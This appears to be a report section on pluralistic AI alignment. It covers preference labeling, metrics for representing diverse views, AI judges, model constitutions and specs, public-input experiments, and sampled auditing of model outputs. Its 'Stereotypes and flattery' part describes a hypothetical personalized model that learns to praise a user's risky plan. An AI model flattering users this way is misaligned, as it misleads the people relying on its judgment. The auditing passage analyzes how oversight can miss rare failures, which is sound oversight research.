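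For short answers, 80,000 comparisons take about 4,000 hours, which a large developer can afford. For agent tasks that take two hours to check, the same number of comparisons takes 160,000 hours, and every group needs enough members qualified to check them. Pluralism is therefore most expensive for the same work that made human labels scarce.

Sharing information between groups reduces the number of labels but pulls unusual groups towards the average. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, recommend such pooling for small groups as long as researchers state their assumptions. A simple version is

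estimate = (n × group's average + k × overall average) / (n + k)

where n is the number of people sampled from the group and k sets how much the overall average counts. Suppose 80% of a group prefers A, compared with 50% of everyone, and k is 75. With 25 people from the group, the estimate is 57.5%, and most of the group's distinctive preference has disappeared. With 1,000 people, it is about 78%.

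Automation can partly make up for a shortage of labels from each user. *PerSPL* (2026) starts with a few labeled comparisons per user and a large pool of unlabeled answers. The reward model predicts which of these answers each user would prefer, then trains on these predictions along with the real labels. The same answer can get different predicted labels for different users. This may help the model apply what it knows about a user to new kinds of answers, but the predictions add no new evidence about that user. If the first few labels were careless or atypical, the model could become more confident in the wrong preferences.

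### What counts as proof?

Wu and Bodhwani argue that anyone who claims pluralism has to specify both what the model should do and whose preferences it should represent. They then ask what evidence each aim requires.

A model with Overton pluralism, which presents the range of reasonable views, must include the views people hold and avoid inventing others. If people hold four views and the model presents five, three of which match, it covers 75% of people's views, but only 60% of the views it presents are ones people hold. Scoring the model by how many views it presents would give it credit for the invented ones.

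Steerable pluralism requires a model's answers to move closer to those of real people with the requested perspective. A model told to answer as a retired teacher may change its answers a lot and still end up further from what retired teachers think. A test of steerability should also include questions on which groups agree, because a model that relies on stereotypes will produce false differences there.

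For distributional pluralism, researchers compare the model's proportions with people's. One common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of proportions. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example of how it can mislead. A population has two equal halves, and the model reverses their preferences:

| | Half 1 choosing A | Half 2 choosing A | Everyone choosing A |
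|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The distance is zero for the whole population, but within each half it is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6, because A and B are each off by 60 points. The errors cancel only when researchers combine the halves, so a developer could report perfect agreement with a country's population while getting every group in it badly wrong.

The distance can also be small when the model leaves out a view entirely. If 70%, 20% and 10% of people prefer each of three answers, and the model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten prefers.

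By these standards, the evidence for the four families is thin. GPT-4 simulated both groups in MaxMin's test. The tests of distributional reward models measured resistance to jailbreaks and general quality, not whether a policy reflected the actual split in people's preferences. *P-GenRM* and He and colleagues used real people's choices, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that predicting individuals' preferences doesn't show that a system represents the disagreement in a population.

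Only 29 of the 70 works named both a clear aim and a real population. The table shows how many addressed each combination of aim and population, with some works counted more than once.

| Aim | Whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | none | none |
| Steerable | none | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

No work in the survey tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country, or within a group such as young women. To fill this gap, Wu and Bodhwani suggest putting the same contested question to several well-sampled groups, collecting the views in each, and recording which views each group considers reasonable. The empty cell for steerable pluralism matters less, because it depends partly on how they classified the works. They also caution that the wider field may not have the same gaps as the works they found.

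### Stereotypes and flattery

One objection to personalization is that profiles encourage stereotyping. If a profile describes someone as a religious retired teacher from a small town, a judge may pick traditional answers regardless of what this teacher thinks. One response is to use the person's own choices instead of demographic labels. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using labels to define groups and check results for each group, not to assume what a member believes.

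Inferring preferences from people's choices, rather than from traits such as religion or age, reduces stereotyping but doesn't remove it. A model given three of someone's choices infers their other preferences from people who chose similarly. These guesses may be less offensive than ones based on religion or age, but they can be just as wrong. Letting users see and correct what the model has inferred would help, and Wu and Bodhwani call for studies of whether users can do this in practice.

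Another objection is that a model trained to please each user will tell people what they want to hear. Suppose a user always prefers answers that praise their business plans. A personalized reward model will learn to reward praise, even for a plan likely to lose the user's savings. An ordinary reward model can make this mistake too, but it also learns from people who prefer frank criticism.

One way to limit flattery is to personalize only matters of taste and value, and keep one standard for facts and safety. For example, a developer could add at most 2 points to an answer's score for matching personal preferences and subtract 5 for a serious factual error, so that flattery could not offset the error. This works if someone can identify the errors, but whether a business plan is promising is partly a matter of judgment, and some people who ask for encouragement have good reasons for wanting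 it.

The tests of personalized methods described here can't show how serious the problem is, because *P-GenRM* and He and colleagues both measured how well a model predicted people's choices. A model that learns to flatter a user who likes flattery scores well on that measure.

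## Who decides what an automated judge prefers?

A developer who personalizes matters of taste but keeps one standard for facts and safety has to decide which questions count as matters of taste. Annotators made many of these decisions case by case, sometimes with few instructions. When an AI judge applies written criteria, the people who write the criteria and check how the judge applies them make the decisions instead. At Anthropic and OpenAI, these people are mostly employees, although both companies have experimented with asking the public.

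### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne asks why a developer should act on an annotator's judgment at all, and distinguishes three possible reasons:

- **Extension:** the annotator judges as the designers would if they had time. Designers who disagree with a label can simply overrule it.
- **Evidence:** the annotator knows something the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or what a community thinks, such as whether a word is offensive.
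- **Authority:** the annotators belong to a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer has agreed to let them decide. It should then follow their decision even if it would have chosen differently.

The role annotators play affects how a developer should choose and check them. High agreement is a good sign if they are applying the designers' wishes or reporting facts. If they represent a divided public, they should disagree, and removing dissenters makes them less representative.

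InstructGPT fits the extension category, because OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences. Coyne puts Anthropic's first assistants in the evidence category, because crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. If a company claims the public decided but screens annotators for agreement with its staff, it may appear to have passed on responsibility for harm while keeping control, which Coyne compares to laundering.

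The recommended remedy is to collect different kinds of judgment separately:

| Question | Recommended role |
|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about opinion |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | Authority |

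The election example is debatable. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but argues that refusing to give it raises issues of democratic legitimacy. Sorensen and colleagues' test would leave less room for a vote, because anyone can verify who won.

### Can an AI judge take over these roles?

Extension is the easiest role to automate because designers can label a sample themselves, compare the judge's verdicts with theirs and correct it where they differ. However, written rules leave gaps that the judge has to fill. Under one rule in OpenAI's specification, the model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that a model could read this rule in many ways and rank answers differently as a result. An AI judge therefore extends the designers' wishes reliably only where they have written them down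 clearly or checked its work.

Constitutional AI fills such gaps with whatever the judge learned in pretraining. Coyne treats this as a kind of evidence, drawn from a vast amount of text, about what words like "harmful" mean to people. But nobody selected the writers of that text to represent a population.

Whether an AI judge can provide evidence about facts depends on its accuracy. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system was more accurate on average than untrained people, but several AI judges that share errors provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent sources.

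Evidence about opinion is harder to automate. People can provide it by judging accurately what others think or by belonging to a representative sample. An AI judge can only do the first, and because opinions change, developers need fresh human answers to test it. The results from He and colleagues are discouraging because their AI judges did worst with people who often disagreed with the majority.

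Authority can't pass to an AI judge in the same way. Even if a judge could perfectly predict the result of a public vote, the developer would only have evidence of how people would vote, without a vote having taken place. An AI judge could still carry out a decision made by a representative group, just as a civil servant can apply a law without the power to pass one. The public's authority would then depend on its part in writing the rules.

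### Who writes the rules now?

Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models on January 21, 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists senior Anthropic staff and "several Claude models" as authors, so existing models helped write the document that shapes their successors. Anthropic also thanks colleagues and external reviewers. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the outside experts came from fields including law, psychology and philosophy. Such experts contribute their knowledge, which is evidence in Coyne's sense, but they don't represent the public.

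The 2022 version of Constitutional AI used 16 short principles. Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the new constitution has 84 pages and that its main intended reader is Claude itself. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. Its wording can therefore affect training through both an AI judge's choices and the text the model imitates.

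OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first released in 2024 and wrote mainly for people to read and debate. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose an edit, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. The latest update listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) is from August 18, 2026. Among other things, it clarified how models should treat false premises and what kinds of relationship are appropriate with teenage users.

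The Model Spec divides rules into hard limits, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, and defaults, which users or developers can change. A user can get a harsher tone or a particular point of view, but not help making a bomb. People who dislike a default can replace it, which handles some disagreement without a vote. Who writes the hard limits matters more, because they apply to everyone. The public is also least likely to influence these limits, since OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public suggestions for higher-ranking rules.

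OpenAI argues that even a very capable model needs such a document. In its view, intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but it can't determine how to trade one value against another. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, it would decide which requests to refuse, and people would have no text to argue about. This is a good reason to write rules down, but it doesn't settle who should write them.

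### Asking the public

Collective Constitutional AI, which Saffron Huang and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2024, was an early attempt to let the public write the rules. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals online. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting constitution. This model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's own principles, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Coyne sees the project as different from ordinary Constitutional AI because the AI judge extends the wishes of a representative group instead of the designers'.

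OpenAI's 2025 survey asked people to judge answers instead of rules. It recruited about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects. For every prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their ranking. A model had written three of the four answers to reflect different opinions.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

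The 80% figure does not show that people approve of 80% of the rules. The model had learned from human preferences in earlier training, so it may have agreed with people partly for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. It would be useful to have the model rank the answers without the document and see how far agreement falls.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read people's responses, proposed changes and had a model check whether the written explanations supported those changes. In the other, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. The researcher noticed that people wanted models to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

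OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt, taking into account product plans, safety policy and risks the participants had not considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they meant, and it warned that so much automation might give the process too little legitimacy. The survey's immediate effect was on the text of the Model Spec. OpenAI did not train otherwise identical models with and without the changes to see what difference they made.

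### When the public writes the rubrics

The same survey let participants influence the scoring criteria. For each prompt, they rated six criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) removed unusable entries and published about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts in *CoVal*. Some of the criteria directly conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another calls for relevant Islamic context.

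To score an answer with the full set, the researchers add up the contributions of the criteria it meets, then divide by the highest achievable total. Each criterion contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10, and that no one else saw, also contributes 10. The formula gives individual suggestions considerable weight. But if eight people rate a criterion at 10 and eight rate it at −10, the average is zero and the criterion contributes nothing, although all 16 feel strongly about it.

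A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in the group. They tested both versions on new answers to 140 prompts, with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. The rubrics' scores ordered pairs of answers the same way as the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, but matched individuals' choices only a little over 60% of the time. The short version did as well as the full one, so a developer who checked only the scores could conclude that the conflicting criteria made no difference.

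### Can an AI agent represent someone?

Participants in surveys of this kind can't argue with one another. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf. They recruited 746 people in the United States, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person took part in three processes, in random order, to divide a budget among four priorities, such as ways of protecting privacy from AI systems.

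| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Representation by an agent | Gave an interview, then an agent debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one model wrote the budget | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the results of a questionnaire people filled in after each process. In the direct comparison in the table, the share was a little over half.

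Direct discussion also included no other humans. The other debaters represented invented people, so the experiment can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people, about half preferred that and half preferred agents. The study produced a budget, not a trained model, so how this approach would affect a model's behavior remains unknown.

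Critics could object that such agents only simulate consent. An agent may have access to what someone said in an interview, but that person hasn't heard the counterarguments or accepted the outcome. One participant reported having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

Anthis and colleagues' own tests with invented people give some support to this objection. They first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents wrote rules for groups of AI systems. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The invented people also rated how well rules from discussions they had no part in represented their views, and the average score was 3.97 out of 5. The researchers then switched to budgets to force some disagreement.

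They respond to such concerns by arguing that agents should serve "as an amplifier of human input rather than a replacement". Agents could take part in discussions that require technical training or rely on confidential information, where the public would otherwise have no say. Most participants also thought their agent had represented them accurately.

That is a reasonable case for using agents to inform decisions, but it doesn't establish consent. Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points during direct discussion and 13.9 when an agent represented them. Some of this change may be inconsistency, but people probably also changed their minds, and an agent represents only the views they held in the interview. Asking people to approve or reject the result would help. Approval would be harder to get if an agent represented a whole community, a possible extension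 that Anthis and colleagues suggest, because no single person could approve the result for everyone.

Representation can also be unequal. In 6,000 discussions among agents built on Google's Gemini models, the researchers measured how much the final budget overlapped with the one each invented person wanted. If someone wants to split the money 40–30–20–10 and the group chooses 25–25–25–25, the overlap is 80 points out of 100. The overlap averaged 75.0 points for people with an agent in the discussion and 68.8 for people without one, so having an agent added about 6 points.

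Each extra 10 words per message added 0.36 points, so an agent told to write 100 words instead of 5 gained about 3.4 points, more than half the gain from having an agent. The least cooperative agents scored about 3 points higher than the most cooperative, and agents that spoke later in each round also did better. A system of representatives would need limits on how much agents say and a fair order of turns, or people who knew how to instruct their agents would have more influence than everyone else.

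### Does human control become infeasible?

The claim that people can no longer govern models at scale combines three jobs. One is reviewing every output, which is infeasible for a large developer. Reviewing the 8 million short answers in the earlier example would take 400,000 hours, and a widely used chatbot writes far more answers than that.

Auditing a random sample takes much less time than checking every answer. Suppose 2% of a model's answers break a rule. A developer can estimate this rate to within about 0.3 percentage points by checking 10,000 randomly chosen answers. At 3 minutes per answer, this takes 500 hours, whether the model has written 8 million answers or 8 billion.

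Rare failures are the main exception. If one answer in a million is catastrophic, a sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require about 3 million answers and 150,000 hours of review. An AI judge could search for suspicious cases and pass them to people, but it may miss those that fall in its blind spots. Audits also need reviewers who can recognize a violation. Small groups need separate samples, because an overall average would hide how they are treated.

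OpenAI has released an evaluation suite that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. The examples can show where a model misreads a rule, but they are selected scenarios, so they don't measure how often it breaks the rule in ordinary use.

Applying the rules during development is harder than setting them, which doesn't take longer when a model writes more. OpenAI found that its internal reviewers knew what the Model Spec was intended to mean but couldn't provide the hundreds of thousands of rankings needed to develop and test new rules. An AI ranker produced them instead, and people could have audited a sample.

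OpenAI also expects that having researchers read people's responses will stop working as it consults more people, but they could read a sample of those too. A random sample of 1,000 people estimates a majority's size to within about 3 percentage points, however large the population. Larger surveys help developers study small groups and give more people a say, but they aren't needed to learn what most people think. Human control over rules and audits is therefore feasible, and how much of that control the public gets depends mainly on what companies are willing to share.

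### A say in the categories

People can contribute a lot of data without gaining much control. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes "outcome pluralism", in which a system's answers reflect different views, from "procedural pluralism", in which the people affected can challenge or revise the system's categories, evidence and aggregation methods.

One of Mushkani's examples is a project to train an image generator on what makes a public space inclusive. Over two years, 30 community organizations helped develop 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. The project then collected 37,710 image comparisons and used majority votes to turn them into training pairs. People preferred the trained model's images more often than the original's, but many comparisons still ended in a neutral verdict. A neutral verdict might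 mean that someone liked both images equally, or that a picture couldn't show whether a place was safe. Recording such verdicts as a win for one image would discard that information.

Mushkani accepts simplification, which training any model requires, as long as developers explain their choices, record dissent and give people a way to appeal. By that standard, OpenAI's survey was mainly outcome pluralism. Participants could add criteria, but OpenAI selected the prompts, and participants had no vote on the final rules.

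### What companies have to disclose

Outsiders can judge these processes only if companies document them. An earlier paper, *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025), proposed an AI Pluralism Index that scores companies on participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability, with equal weight for each. Companies get credit only for practices backed by public evidence. A feedback form earns nothing unless the company publishes what it did with the feedback, and a consultation limited to one country or region earns half credit.

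The index reports a range when evidence is missing. Suppose a company has public evidence on 4 of 10 indicators in a category, with an average score of 0.75. Counting the other six as zero gives 0.30, ignoring them gives 0.75, and counting them as perfect gives 0.90. The range is wide because outsiders know so little. But a company with good records can score well even if its models give everyone the majority's answer, because the index measures how companies make decisions, not what their models do.

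*Annex XI* of the EU's AI Act lists what developers of general-purpose models must document, in proportion to the model's size and risk. Point 2(b), in the Council's text (2024), covers training methods, the reasons for key design choices and what the model "is designed to optimise for". Point 2(c), in a copy published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, covers the type and provenance of the data used for training, testing and validation.

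Point 2(b) doesn't mention annotators or AI judges, but it would be hard to explain what a policy optimizes for without describing the reward model or judge that scores it. Preference comparisons are also training data, so their provenance should include whether people or models made them. A developer could probably satisfy both points without recording the annotators' countries and ages, or how often its judge contradicts a minority. Outsiders would need those details to assess pluralism, and early developers disclosed more of them than recent ones have.

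Companies that sign the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), a voluntary code of practice, commit to keeping their documentation up to date and giving relevant information to businesses that build on their models. Regulators can request the documentation, but it isn't meant for the public, so users who want to know whose preferences a judge applies still depend on what its developer chooses to publish.
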